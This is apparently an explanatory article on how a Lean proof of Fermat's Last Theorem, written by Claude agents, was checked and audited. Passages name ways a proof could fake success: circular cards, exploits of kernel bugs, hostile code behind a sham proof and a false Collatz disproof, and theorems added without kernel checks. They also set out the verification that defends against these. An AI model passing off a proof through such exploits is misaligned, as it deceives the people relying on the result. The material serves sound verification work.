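Wiles's and Ribet's papers never mention universes, but they cite work that does. In the 1960s Alexander Grothendieck and his collaborators rebuilt algebraic geometry with very general tools. To handle some very large collections, they assumed that universes exist, which are sets closed under the usual operations of set theory. This assumption is as strong as assuming that inaccessible cardinals exist.

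In Hanson's *Consistency strength bounds from Lean proofs* (2025), another discussion thread, Buzzard strongly disputes some logicians' conclusion that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depends on such cardinals. Wiles does use étale cohomology, a method from Grothendieck's school for attaching algebraic invariants to geometric objects. The first books on it defined some of these invariants by taking a limit over a collection too large to be a set, which required moving up one universe. Pierre Deligne later showed that a limit over an ordinary set gives the same answer. According to Buzzard, nothing that Wiles relies on needs universes, and people who claimed otherwise had looked at the references without understanding the proof.

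McLarty agrees that number theorists always knew how to do without universes in particular applications. Hanson asked how anyone could be certain, without a computer check, that the whole proof avoids them. The question is fair, since the claim covers everything Wiles cites, but McLarty's own work makes it much less pressing.

### How little might be enough

Logicians have asked whether the theorem follows from assumptions far weaker than ZFC. The table lists the main systems, from strongest to weakest.

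| System | What it assumes | Does it prove Fermat's Last Theorem? |
|---|---|---|
| ZFC with inaccessible cardinals | Standard set theory and sets that serve as universes | Yes, given Claude's proof and Bresolin and Mamino's theorem |
| ZFC | Standard set theory | Yes, by Wiles's argument as Buzzard describes it |
| Finite order arithmetic | Natural numbers, sets of them, sets of those sets, and so on through any finite number of levels | Grothendieck's tools are available here |
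| Peano arithmetic | Natural numbers and induction, with no infinite sets as objects | Very likely, but nobody has shown it |
| Elementary function arithmetic | Exponentials and a restricted form of induction | Unknown |

McLarty showed in 2020 that even Grothendieck's largest tools work in finite order arithmetic, with essentially the original definitions and proofs. The known proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem mention only very low levels of sets. So anyone who accepts ZFC has no logical reason to avoid these tools.

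Getting the proof down to Peano arithmetic is much harder. That system can still describe fractions, algebraic numbers and polynomials, because a finite list of whole numbers can encode each one. A real number may need infinitely many digits, so although Peano arithmetic can prove that 1.41² < 2 < 1.42², it can't describe arbitrary real numbers. It also can't define the symmetries of the algebraic numbers, on which Galois representations depend, because each symmetry acts on infinitely many numbers.

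In 2011 the logician Angus Macintyre proposed replacing every infinite object in the proof with finite approximations. This causes little difficulty for the argument up to Ribet's theorem, and it probably works for Ribet's theorem too. The main obstacle is modularity, because Taylor and Wiles combine infinitely many stages into a ring of power series, and arguments that need an exact limit are a problem for Peano arithmetic. Each such step would need a finite version. The program was unfinished when McLarty described it in 2024, but McLarty considers it "overwhelmingly likely" that Peano arithmetic proves the theorem.

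If Peano arithmetic proves Fermat's Last Theorem, some weaker system does too. A proof uses only finitely many of Peano arithmetic's infinitely many axioms, and any finite set of them is strictly weaker than the whole.

Harvey Friedman has conjectured that every theorem published in the *Annals of Mathematics* that concerns only finite objects can be proved in a weak system called elementary function arithmetic. Fermat's Last Theorem is an obvious test case, since Wiles's paper appeared in the *Annals*. McLarty knows of no clear counterexample, but Macintyre sees little evidence that such a weak system could prove the modularity theorem.

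### Why the formal proof doesn't settle the question

A proof shows that its assumptions are sufficient, not that they are necessary. Claude's agents had no reason to minimize the number of axioms, and another proof of the same theorem might use fewer.

Even the assumptions of this proof are hard to measure, because universes are everywhere in Lean. Buzzard has said that his formalization will reintroduce the universes that Wiles avoided, and the same applies to Claude's. Just defining a group in Lean involves a function whose values lie in `Type`. Buzzard recalls that Carneiro once wrote a program to count the universes a Lean proof uses, and the result for a trivial fact about finite sets was `Type 4`. Such a count is a valid but very loose upper limit on the assumptions.

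The form of a theorem also doesn't show whether its Lean proof would work in ZFC, so one has to examine the proof itself. "ZFC is consistent" has the same logical form as Fermat's Last Theorem, since both are claims that no number or list of numbers passes a certain mechanical test. Lean can prove both, but ZFC can't prove its own consistency unless ZFC is inconsistent.

Carneiro hopes to automate this, and described work toward a tool for it in a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute. The tool would interpret `Type` as an "almost-universe", a smaller set whose existence is provable in ZFC, and then check that no construction in the proof leads out of that set. Claude's proof would suit such a tool well, since a program can examine every step and every cited theorem.

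Even a successful check would show only that the proof works in ZFC, which Buzzard regards as settled, and not that it works in Peano arithmetic. Lean's `Prop` allows a statement to quantify over all statements, including itself, and Carneiro thinks a program is much less likely to be able to remove this feature from a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

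## How Claude's proof was checked from end to end

When the last card closed on the evening of 17 August 2026, Prove2Me had checked 29,511 separate proofs, many of which assumed the results of other cards, but no program had checked the proof as a whole. Anthropic's team then recompiled the cards, joined them into a single Lean project and ran two further tools on the result. Buzzard later repeated part of this work.

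### What Prove2Me checks

A card contains a description in ordinary language, a list of imports and a formal statement that ends in `sorry`. To prove the statement, an agent submits a Lean file with a theorem named `solution`. Chen and colleagues explain that the platform compiles the file and checks that the type of `solution` is exactly the card's statement. The file may not contain a `sorry` or declare a new axiom.

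It may, however, import other cards, even unproved ones. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem about *n*-dimensional cubes that Hao Huang proved in 2019. If you choose more than half of the corners, at least one chosen corner has √*n* or more chosen neighbors. For example, if you choose five of the eight corners of an ordinary cube, at least one of them has two or more chosen neighbors. Huang's proof combines three lemmas about matrices. An agent can write the combination first, importing the lemmas as statements without proofs, and leave those proofs to other agents.

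The platform compiles such a proof against only those statements. An agent working on one lemma therefore doesn't have to download or compile the theorem above it, and a new proof of one card doesn't require recompiling the others. Nobody can edit a statement after submitting it, so a lemma can't change once other proofs rely on it.

### Why "Proved" was not yet enough

Fermat's Last Theorem got its mark at 10 p.m. because the platform's database recorded a proof for every card below it. Lean had never compiled the final theorem together with all the proofs it depends on, so the mark could have been wrong if the platform's records contained an error.

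One danger is circular proof, in which two cards each rely on the other. Suppose one card states that 0 = 1 and another that 1 = 0. Each follows from the other in one line because equality works in both directions, so both files compile even though both statements are false. Prove2Me should leave both cards open forever, because neither can count as proved until the other does, but this depends on its software working correctly.

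A parent card might also import a statement that differs from the one its child proves. The platform compares types to prevent this, and the comparison has to detect redefined symbols like Rute's +.

Lean's usual test for missing proofs, which looks for `sorryAx` in the axiom list, doesn't help when checking a single card. The imported statements end in `sorry`, so `sorryAx` appears in the list whether or not somebody has proved those statements elsewhere.

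Some agents were careful about this. One called the event a "Historic moment (modulo re-check)". At 10:25 p.m., when a person on the team asked whether the whole theorem was now formalized, an agent explained that the platform checks cards one at a time. It wrote that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check" until the whole tree passed a separate check.

The agent also set out the plan for that check. The team would fetch every card and recompile it outside the platform, match each proof's type to its card, and confirm that each proof used only the three standard axioms and the children it declared. The team would also check that the dependency graph had no cycles and that every branch ended in a card with a complete proof of its own.

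The table lists the checks that Anthropic and Buzzard went on to report.

| Check | What it could expose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recompiling the cards outside the platform, 18 August | A card marked as proved whose file doesn't compile | All 29,511 recompiled |
| Building one Lean project, 19 August | Circular proofs, mismatched statements, a `sorry` or a fourth axiom | Passed |
| Comparator | A different final statement, or a theorem that skipped the kernel | Passed |
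| Nanoda | A proof that relies on a bug only in Lean's own kernel | Accepted every declaration |
| Buzzard's compilation and comparator run | A mistake in Anthropic's report | Passed |

### From separate cards to a single build

Anthropic does not report separate results for the type comparison and the test for circular dependencies, but building everything as one Lean project makes both unnecessary. Each proof uses the actual theorems it depends on instead of bare statements of them, so the build fails if one has the wrong type. Circular dependencies are impossible because Lean must finish compiling a file before another file can import it. The axiom list for the final theorem now covers everything down to Mathlib and Lean's core, so a `sorry` anywhere in the proof would appear in that list.

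The team set the build to fail unless the final theorem depended on exactly the three standard axioms. This check also rules out the trick in the sham proof by Trail of Bits, although the string bug behind that trick was still in Lean in August.

The same build derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from Claude's. Mathlib's statement assumes that *a*, *b* and *c* are not zero, whereas Claude's assumes that they are greater than zero. These conditions are equivalent for natural numbers, but Lean still requires a proof of that.

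On the evening of 17 August, the agent had expected a single build to require about a week of removing duplicates, such as a basic lemma that appears in over 300 files. Joining the files can also break proofs that worked before, because a tactic may behave differently when more rules are available to it. The project therefore contains generated preambles that switch off many of these rules, and these preambles make up 31% of its bytes.

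A clean build of the project takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. If all the cores were busy throughout, a single core would need more than three weeks to do the same work. Anyone may download the proof and check it, but few mathematicians have a machine like this.

### Comparator and nanoda

Anthropic ran comparator and nanoda on the files it was about to release. For comparator, the team wrote a reference file that contains the theorem's statement and imports only Mathlib, so none of the definitions in the statement can come from Claude's 13 million lines. Comparator confirmed that the proof establishes this statement, found no additional axioms, and rechecked the entire proof with Lean's kernel.

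Running the kernel again is useful because Lean doesn't normally recheck a compiled file when another file imports it. Code that runs during compilation could, in principle, add a theorem without sending it to the kernel, and later files would use that theorem as if it had been checked. When comparator exports the proof and checks it from the beginning, it also checks any theorem added this way.

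In its announcement, Anthropic simplifies this slightly by stating that comparator matched the theorem to Mathlib's version. According to the companion document, comparator matched the theorem to the reference file, and the single build then derived Mathlib's version.

Nanoda needed two small changes to run faster on a proof of this size. Anthropic published both and states that they leave nanoda's typing rules unchanged. They still deserve a careful reading, because code meant only to save time can make a checker unsound, as happened with the remembered comparisons in Lean's kernel. Unlike the proof, the two patches are short enough for a person to read.

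### Buzzard's run and his search for cheating

Buzzard compiled the code, ran comparator on it and reported on Xena that "it checks out". He counted over 13.4 million lines and found that they take nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

This makes it very unlikely that Anthropic misreported the result. It adds much less protection against kernel bugs, because Buzzard doesn't mention running nanoda as well. Anthropic also gave him access to a machine with 500 GB of memory.

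Comparator's full guarantee requires running it on a machine where nobody has compiled the proof before, and neither Anthropic nor Buzzard mentions doing this. It matters only if the proof contains hostile code, which Buzzard looked for separately. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he asked an AI agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned himself and found that they defined a convenience tactic.

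This was a sensible place to look, because the kind of code behind the false Collatz disproof would be among these lines. The search relies on the agent having found them all. Buzzard concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely and that the code plainly developed the mathematics the proof needs.

### Lean versions and known bugs

The agents probably wrote the proof in Lean 4.30. About two weeks after the run, Claude described moving the files from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and to the matching version of Mathlib. The move changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 needed individual repairs.

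Repairs of this kind are normal after an update. According to the release notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026), a stricter comparison of types can stop tactics from applying lemmas that worked before. But about a quarter of the proof files had changed since an agent closed the last card, so the later checks matter more than the first recompilation.

Version 4.33.0 came out on 10 August, in the middle of the run. It fixes the missing check on leftover variables and the bug behind the Collatz disproof. If one of Claude's proofs had depended on either bug, the new kernel should have rejected it. For these bugs, it doesn't matter which version of nanoda Anthropic used.

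It is less clear whether the checks included the fixes in version 4.33.1, which blocked Daniel Selsam's three ways of proving `False` on 21 August. The builds of 18 and 19 August were too early to include them. Comparator and nanoda ran later, but Anthropic does not state the exact release of Lean 4.33 or the version of nanoda. According to The Next Web, Buzzard said that OpenAI's models had reviewed Lean's code and found no soundness problems in the version used. Those models had found three such problems in 4.33.0, so his remark fits 4.33.1 better.

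If the final checks did use Lean 4.33.0, nanoda makes up for most of the missing fixes. The exception is the fix for a bug in how the kernel handles stuck types. According to the release notes for 4.33.1 (Lean, 2026), nanoda also accepted the false proof based on that bug.

Claude's proof is very unlikely to depend on the bug. The known exploit needs specially constructed input, and Buzzard found no sign of code written to produce it. Some cards closed surprisingly fast. On 16 August, for example, an agent took 2 hours and 16 minutes to finish a step that the agents had expected to take weeks. But the proof of that step has 7,300 lines, far more than an exploit would need, and the agent explained that a proof from two days earlier already contained the hard part.

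Anthropic and Buzzard both published their results on 4 September, so their reports don't cover later versions of Lean. By 19 September a separate project, FLT, was building with version 4.34.0, according to Reservoir, Lean's package index. Moving Claude's proof to a new version could mean thousands more repairs, but the proof can be rechecked without moving it. Lean can export the existing proof terms as text for a newer kernel or a newer nanoda to check. A successful check by a kernel with the August fixes would remove the remaining doubt about the stuck-type bug.

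### How the agents reviewed statements

All these checks concern finished proofs, but before agents tried to prove a new statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. Anthropic reports that this caught several false statements early.

In one review on the second day, an agent checked the claim that the only rational points on the curve *y*² + *y* = *x*³ + *x*² − 9*x* − 15 are (5, 9), (5, −10) and the point at infinity. It substituted the first two into the equation and got 90 on both sides each time. It relied on John Cremona's published tables of elliptic curves to confirm that there are no others. Human referees do much the same when they calculate what they can and trust the literature for the rest.

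The kernel can't replace this review, because it only accepts or rejects the proofs it is given. A sound kernel rejects every attempted proof of a false statement, but it also rejects bad proofs of true statements, so a rejection doesn't show whether the statement is false or only the proof is bad.

Meanwhile, other agents may be using the false statement to prove the cards above it. The kernel will accept those proofs because they are correct given that assumption. They may be unusually easy, since anything follows from a contradiction. A whole branch can then appear almost finished even though its last open card, the false statement, can never be proved.

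The kernel can confirm that a statement is false only if somebody proves its negation. Prove2Me accepts such disproofs. During the work on Huang's theorem, one agent disproved a lemma that another had proposed, then added a missing boundary condition. The corrected lemma completed the branch. But somebody has to suspect an error before trying to disprove a statement, and a formal disproof takes more work than an informal counterexample.

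Early review can save a lot of time. At 10:10 a.m. on the ninth day of the Fermat run, an agent found that a statement was false. The agents corrected it, and by 12:54 p.m. they had proved the entire branch that depended on it.

### Two mistakes by reviewers

On the morning of the last day, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma. It had argued that a particular case would work but hadn't calculated it. Another reviewer did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that used the lemma.

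The second mistake came to light that evening, about an hour and a half before the run ended. It concerned maps between abelian schemes, which generalize elliptic curves, but elliptic curves are enough to show the problem. Let *F* and *G* be two maps from one curve to another, and let *r* be a whole number greater than 1. Suppose that

*rF*(*P*) = *rG*(*P*)

for every point *P*. The reviewer had cancelled *r* and concluded that *F* = *G*. This is wrong, because *F*(*P*) and *G*(*P*) could differ by a point *T* for which *rT* = 0. The same thing happens on a 12-hour clock. Doubling 1 gives 2, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is also 2 o'clock, but 1 and 7 are different times.

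Cancellation does work if the multiplication comes first. If *F*(*rP*) = *G*(*rP*) for every *P*, then *F* and *G* agree everywhere, because every point on the curve is *r* times some point when we allow complex coordinates. The reviewer had mistakenly applied this argument to the case where the multiplication comes second.

If both maps respect the addition of points, the conclusion can be justified another way. Their difference then also respects addition, and *r* times that difference is zero, so the difference itself must be zero. But the lemma was false as written, because it did not require the maps to respect addition and so allowed a map that shifts every point by *T*. Anthropic has not verified the mathematics in the excerpts it published, but this counterexample is easy to check by hand.

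After another agent objected to the lemma, the reviewer acknowledged the mistake and decided to post a correction. Two and a half hours earlier, an agent had cancelled on the wrong side in its own work and noticed it immediately. Since all the agents ran on the same model, a second reviewer may be prone to the same mistakes as the first. Review by these agents is a weaker safeguard than having several human experts with different backgrounds read a proof.

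Missing an error of this kind would have wasted the agents' time, but it would not have put the final theorem in doubt. A sound kernel would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma, so every card that depended on it would have stayed open until somebody found the mistake or another route.

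## Whether the checked statements mean what they should

A sound kernel never accepts a proof of a false lemma, but it will accept a valid proof of a true lemma with a misleading name. For example, a card about "modular" curves might use a definition of "modular" that number theorists wouldn't recognize. A formal statement is faithful if it means the same as the mathematical statement it stands for. The kernel can't check this because the intended meaning isn't part of its input.

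A reader who just wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true needs only the final statement to be faithful, but would have much more to read before citing Claude's version of Ribet's or Wiles's theorem.

### Reading the final statement

The final statement uses natural numbers, addition, powers, order and equality. Lean defines powers by the rules *a*⁰ = 1 and *a*ⁿ⁺¹ = *a*ⁿ · *a*, and its other definitions here are just as ordinary. Comparator confirmed that they all come from Lean's core and Mathlib. Thousands of other theorems use them, so a mistake in the definition of addition, for example, would have been noticed long ago.

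Even a short statement can have an unintended meaning when it uses other operations. A Lean function must return a value for every input, so Mathlib supplies default values where mathematicians would call an expression undefined. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), a proposal for grading Lean proofs, gives several examples.

| Expression | Value in Lean | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *x*/0 | 0 | Default value |
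| √(−10) | 0 | Default value |
| An infinite sum that diverges | 0 | Default value |
| 12^(1/7) | 1 | Lean can read 1/7 as whole-number division, which gives 0, and 12⁰ = 1 |

Fermat's Last Theorem involves no division, roots or infinite sums, so a reader doesn't have to worry about any of these.

### Why odd definitions cannot weaken the theorem

Suppose an agent wants to prove that *n*² − 1 is a multiple of 8 whenever *n* leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. It proves two lemmas, but has mistakenly defined "prime" to mean "odd":

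1. If *n* leaves remainder 3 on division by 4, then *n* is "prime".
2. If *n* is "prime", then *n*² − 1 is a multiple of 8.

Both lemmas are false if "prime" has its ordinary meaning: 15 leaves remainder 3 but isn't prime, and 2 is prime but 2² − 1 = 3 isn't divisible by 8. Under the agent's definition, both are true, and together they prove the theorem. The theorem holds for 15, for example, since 15² − 1 = 224 = 8 · 28. The word "prime" doesn't appear in the theorem, so the agent's unusual definition doesn't affect what the theorem means.

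The same reasoning applies to a proof of any size. A definition in Lean is an abbreviation, so one could replace every term Claude defined in the proof with its definition, and repeat this until only the terms of Lean and Mathlib remained. The expanded proof would be extremely long, but it would prove the same final statement, which contains none of Claude's definitions.

It also helps to see what would happen if the agents had defined "modular" badly. Leaving out the question of irreducibility, the proof ends with two steps:

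1. Every Frey curve is modular.
2. No Frey curve is modular.

Step 1 of the proof shows that every Frey curve is modular, and step 2 shows that no Frey curve is modular. Together they imply that there are no Frey curves, and therefore no counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem. A bad definition of "modular" can move the difficulty from one step to the other, but it can't remove it. If the definition were so loose that every curve counted as modular, step 1 would be trivial, but step 2 would then mean that no Frey curves exist, which is as hard to prove as Fermat's Last Theorem. If the definition were so strict that no curve counted, step 2 would be trivial and step 1 would be just as hard.

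Mickus and Petkevičius turn this into a rule for auditors. Once the kernel has accepted a complete proof, an auditor needs to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. A strange intermediate lemma, such as log(*x*/*x*) = 0 for every *x* including 0, does not matter. Chen and colleagues rely on the same principle when they let agents on Prove2Me add intermediate lemmas that no human has read.

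The rule applies only if the proof contains no `sorry` and adds no axioms, since an axiom about a badly defined object may be false. But a lemma with extra assumptions is safe, because whoever uses it has to prove those assumptions or carry them into the final theorem, where a reader would see them.

### Asher's audit of the intermediate steps

Nobody should quote the first lemma above as proof that 15 is prime. Anyone who wants to quote part of Claude's proof also has to check the definitions it uses. Two days after Anthropic published the proof, Asher compared selected parts of it with the literature, mainly the exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor.

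Asher used AI agents in two passes. The first agent compared part of a paper with the Lean code and reported where they agreed and differed. A second agent checked this report against the paper and the code, challenged apparent mismatches and looked for Lean declarations the first had missed. The second pass led to corrections of the first agent's mistakes.

The audit begins with the definition of a modular elliptic curve. The core of the Lean definition concerns an equation *W* with whole-number coefficients and a level *N*.

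| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∃ f : CuspForm (CongruenceSubgroup.Gamma0 N) 2` | There is a cusp form *f* of weight 2 and level *N*. |
| `f.IsNormalizedEigenform` | Its expansion begins with *q*, and certain standard operators only multiply it by numbers. |
| `W.IsGoodPrimeFor p → ¬ p ∣ N →` | Take any prime *p* at which *W* behaves well and which doesn't divide *N*. |
| `qCoeff f p = (W.apOfModel p : ℂ)` | The coefficient of *q*ᵖ in *f* is the number that comes from counting points on *W* modulo *p*. |

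In Lean, a curve is modular if some equation for it satisfies this condition at some positive level. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor define modularity geometrically. One of their equivalent conditions is that there is a nonconstant map with rational coefficients from the modular curve X₀(*N*) to the elliptic curve, where *N* is the conductor. For the conductor 11 curve *y*² + *y* = *x*³ − *x*², the Lean definition requires the form that begins *q* − 2*q*² − *q*³, while the geometric condition requires a nonconstant map from X₀(11) to the curve.

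Number theorists know that the two definitions agree from the theorem of Serre and Faltings that Wiles also cited. Asher's agents found no formal version of this connection in Claude's proof. So a mathematician can cite the Lean code for matching coefficients, but needs the published literature to get from matching coefficients to the map.

Asher found a similar difference in the definition of a modular mod *p* representation. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor require the curve's representation to be the same as one attached to a modular form. The Lean definition requires only that the form's coefficients agree with the curve's point counts modulo *p* at all but finitely many primes.

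Even "modulo *p*" needs care here, because the coefficients may not be whole numbers. At level 23, for example, the coefficient of *q*² can be (−1 + √5)/2. Reducing this modulo 11 requires choosing a square root of 5, which can be 4 or 7, since 4² = 16 and 7² = 49 both leave remainder 5. Choosing 4 turns the coefficient into 7, and choosing 7 turns it into 3. Lean's definition handles this by using a maximal ideal, which amounts to making all such choices consistently.

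Asher's audit did not prove in Lean that matching coefficients make the two representations the same. The standard argument on paper is that the traces at almost all primes determine an irreducible representation when *p* is odd. In a passage Anthropic published from the seventh day, one of Claude's agents uses this argument to explain why another card assumes *p* ≠ 2.

None of the differences Asher investigated was shown to be an error in the literature or in Lean. This is useful evidence about the parts he selected, and is what one would expect from a proof that follows a well-understood source. But the audit leaves some correspondences unresolved and covers only a small part of the 29,511 theorems.

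### Restricted versions of famous theorems

Claude's agents saved a lot of work by proving the deep theorems only in the cases they needed. On the fourth day, one agent noticed that a lemma about all semistable curves depended on Ribet's theorem, which the agents had estimated would take months. Proving the lemma for just the Frey curve allowed a shortcut, because the exponent of 2 in that curve's discriminant is never a multiple of *p*.

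| Name | What the classical theorem covers | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mazur | Rational points of finite order on any elliptic curve with rational coefficients | The Frey curve's mod *p* representation is irreducible |
| Langlands–Tunnell | A large class of Galois representations | The Frey curve's mod 3 representation is modular if it is irreducible |
| Wiles | All semistable elliptic curves with rational coefficients | The Frey curve is modular |
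| Ribet | Modular mod *p* representations in general | The Frey curve's representation comes from level 2 |

Every Frey curve comes from a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, so the completed proof shows that there are no Frey curves. Any statement about all Frey curves is therefore vacuously true, including the lemma that every Frey curve has an irreducible mod *p* representation. The proof isn't circular, because the agents proved such lemmas without assuming Fermat's Last Theorem, but a lemma about Frey curves alone can't be applied to any elliptic curve that exists.

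Some definitions also depend on which equation one chooses for a curve. If we set *X* = 25*x* and *Y* = 125*y*, the conductor 11 curve becomes

*Y*² + 125*Y* = *X*³ − 25*X*².

Modulo 5, this equation becomes *Y*² = *X*³, and all three roots of the cubic coincide. This makes 5 look like a bad prime at which the curve isn't semistable, although the original equation shows that 5 is not a bad prime. Claude's assessment, written about two weeks after the run, lists modularity and semistability as properties of a chosen equation. To use a lemma about semistable curves, a mathematician would first have to find a suitable equation.

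The assessment quotes two warnings from the project's internal documentation. One file states that the tree "has not been refereed as mathematics". Another states that none of the versions of the theorems of Ribet, Wiles, Mazur, and Langlands and Tunnell "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". A file in the published repository describes how strong the proved version of each named result is.

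Names can mislead the agents too. After they had proved that the Frey curve's representation is irreducible, a human reviewer commented on which of Mazur's arguments they had used. An agent had to reread the finished statements to determine that it was the 1977 argument, not the better-known one from 1978.

### Statements that rest on a whole theory

Most modern theorems can't be stated in terms of whole numbers and powers. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which is usually introduced as the sum

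1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + ⋯.

This sum converges only if the real part of *s* is greater than 1. The hypothesis is about zeros outside that region, where mathematicians extend the function by other means. Suppose someone defined the zeta function in Lean by the sum alone. Lean gives a divergent sum the value 0, so every *s* with real part ½ would be a zero. G. H. Hardy's theorem that infinitely many zeros lie on this line could then be proved in a few lines of Lean. The Riemann hypothesis would be false, because ¼, which is not on the line, would also be a zero.

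Mathlib avoids this because it develops the theory properly and includes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. That statement was useful when Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

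Few theorems have a statement that experts have already vetted. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion thread started by Rute (2025), Timothy Chow distinguishes famous conjectures from lemmas in preprints. He argues that, even with a cooperative author, an average referee will find it very hard to check that the Lean theorem matches the one in the preprint. Joseph Myers points out in the same thread that a new definition needs supporting lemmas to show that it is correct. A definition is less likely to be wrong if the expected basic facts can be proved from it. The false zeta function would fail this test immediately, since the real one is not zero at ¼.

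Mickus and Petkevičius found mismatches on Prove2Me itself, in a campaign about multiplying large integers quickly. Its theorems claim that a kind of abstract computer can multiply within a given time, so their statements depend on how that computer is defined. The definition was sound, but only three of the five projects marked "Proved" established their full claims. The other two covered special cases with fixed numbers. One person did the audit, so another auditor might judge some of these cases differently.

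A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it comes from. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. The formal theorem doesn't depend on the written argument being right, since the kernel checked the formal proof. But when the two proofs differ, that check provides no evidence for the written one.

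### How often AI-written statements are faithful

Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) report the figure in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, which examines whether Lean can help choose between possible answers to a mathematics problem.

They used 378 short-answer problems from a standard test set. A small language model produced 32 solutions to each problem, and another small model translated the most common answers into Lean statements. A program then searched for proofs and found at least one for 28% of the problems. This gave 314 proved statements, which an automated check sorted into categories:

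| Category | Share | Faithful in the human audit? |
|---|---|---|
| True arithmetic identity | 40.1% | Yes, 6 of 6 |
| True statement with more structure, such as one about divisors | 33.4% | No, 0 of 6 |
| Trivial identity *X* = *X* | 22.9% | No |
| Apparently false | 2.5% | The audited cases were mistakes by the automated check |

One person examined 45 examples, and the researchers weighted the results by category size. The first and last rows add up to about 43%. In one unfaithful example, the problem's answer was 129, and the Lean statement was that some number *n* is greater than 125 and equal to 129. This is true but leaves out the problem's condition, so one could prove the same thing about 130.

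The sample is very small. Even if only 70% of the arithmetic identities were faithful, all six in a sample would be faithful about 12% of the time. Bourigault and colleagues describe the audit as diagnostic, not as a benchmark. The audit tested a 7-billion-parameter model, and no second agent reviewed its statements, so it provides little evidence about the far stronger model that wrote Claude's proof.

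Stronger models do much better. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses a test for problems with a single correct answer. If Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, as with 129 and 130, the formal statement must be unfaithful. The test flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated. The true error rate may be higher, because a statement can be wrong and still allow only one answer.

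*M2F* (2026), a project that formalizes textbooks with AI, reports an even better result. People compared every theorem and lemma in its test set with the source, including the assumptions and the conclusion, and found nothing to correct. But textbook statements are carefully worded and complete, which makes them easier to formalize than a step in a research paper.

### Read-back

Someone who knows the mathematics but not Lean can't compare a formal statement with its source. An AI model could compare them, but current models sometimes accept a weaker statement or fail to recognize a correct one. Mickus and Petkevičius cite results from LeanTrail, a tool that matches papers with Lean code. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged that a statement had been fully formalized, it was wrong 17.9% of the time because the Lean version was weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognized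 only 52.4% of the statements that had been fully formalized.

Prove2Me uses an agent only as a translator and leaves the decision to a person, a method Chen and colleagues call read-back. The agent receives a Lean statement and the definitions it depends on, but not the source. It writes out in ordinary mathematics exactly what the code means, and a person compares this with the source. Withholding the source is important because an agent that had seen it might describe the intended theorem instead of the one in the code.

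Their example comes from a problem of Paul Erdős about writing *n*! as a product of different numbers, all greater than *n* and at most *M*. If *n* = 5 and *M* = 12, then 5! = 120 = 10 · 12. The unused numbers from 6 to 12 are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 11, whose product is 33,264 = 12!/(5!)². The statement in Lean is that a set of these numbers with product *n*! exists exactly when a set with product *M*!/(*n*!)² does.

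The read-back shows that the statement doesn't require one set to consist of the numbers missing from the other, that it includes the case *n* = 0, and that an empty product counts as 1. A person who doesn't know Lean can then decide whether the source means the same.

Read-back could help anyone who wants to reuse the intermediate results of Claude's proof, but it doesn't replace knowledge of the subject. An accurate read-back of Claude's definition of a modular elliptic curve would describe matching coefficients. The reader would still need to know the theorem of Serre and Faltings to see that this definition agrees with the geometric one.

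## Why formalizing a known proof differs from discovering one

Someone formalizing a known proof starts with a theorem that mathematicians already accept, a published proof, and papers that supply most of the steps. As Buzzard wrote in the April 2026 slides *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, "Everyone knows the proof is fine." A person trying to discover a proof starts with a conjecture that may be false, often with no promising route, and that uncertainty affects almost every decision during the search.

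### How a known answer changes the search

On the eighth day of the Fermat run, an agent calculated that a certain symmetry of a modular curve leaves some special points modulo *p* where they are. But a proposition in Ribet's 1990 paper implies that the points can change places. The agent assumed the mistake was its own, rechecked the calculation and found a twist it had missed. Without Ribet's paper, it would have had no sign of the error and might have spent days on a plan that could never work.

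A formalizer can also diagnose failure more easily. When a proof attempt fails, usually either the Lean statement differs from the one in the literature or the chosen method doesn't work. On the third day, for example, an agent learned from another that it had wrongly assumed some coefficients had bounded denominators. It gave up its method but noted that the statement might still be true.

When an attempt to discover a proof fails, it is always possible that the conjecture is false. This was the case for the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra that was disproved in July 2026. Every attempt to prove it was bound to fail, but the failures looked the same as failed attempts to prove a hard but true theorem.

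A published proof also makes it easier to divide the work. Chen and colleagues explain that a project on Prove2Me has milestones, usually copied word for word from the source. Without them, agents might state the same lemma in incompatible ways and be unable to use one another's proofs. The 1995 exposition shows how Mazur's theorem, Langlands–Tunnell and modularity lifting fit together, so agents could work on all of them at once. They proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 97% of them.

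Compare this with an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes. Of about 60 agents, two developed the main ideas and 13 contributed to them. Another 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed. (The 97% doesn't count failed attempts to prove true theorems, so the two runs aren't directly comparable.)

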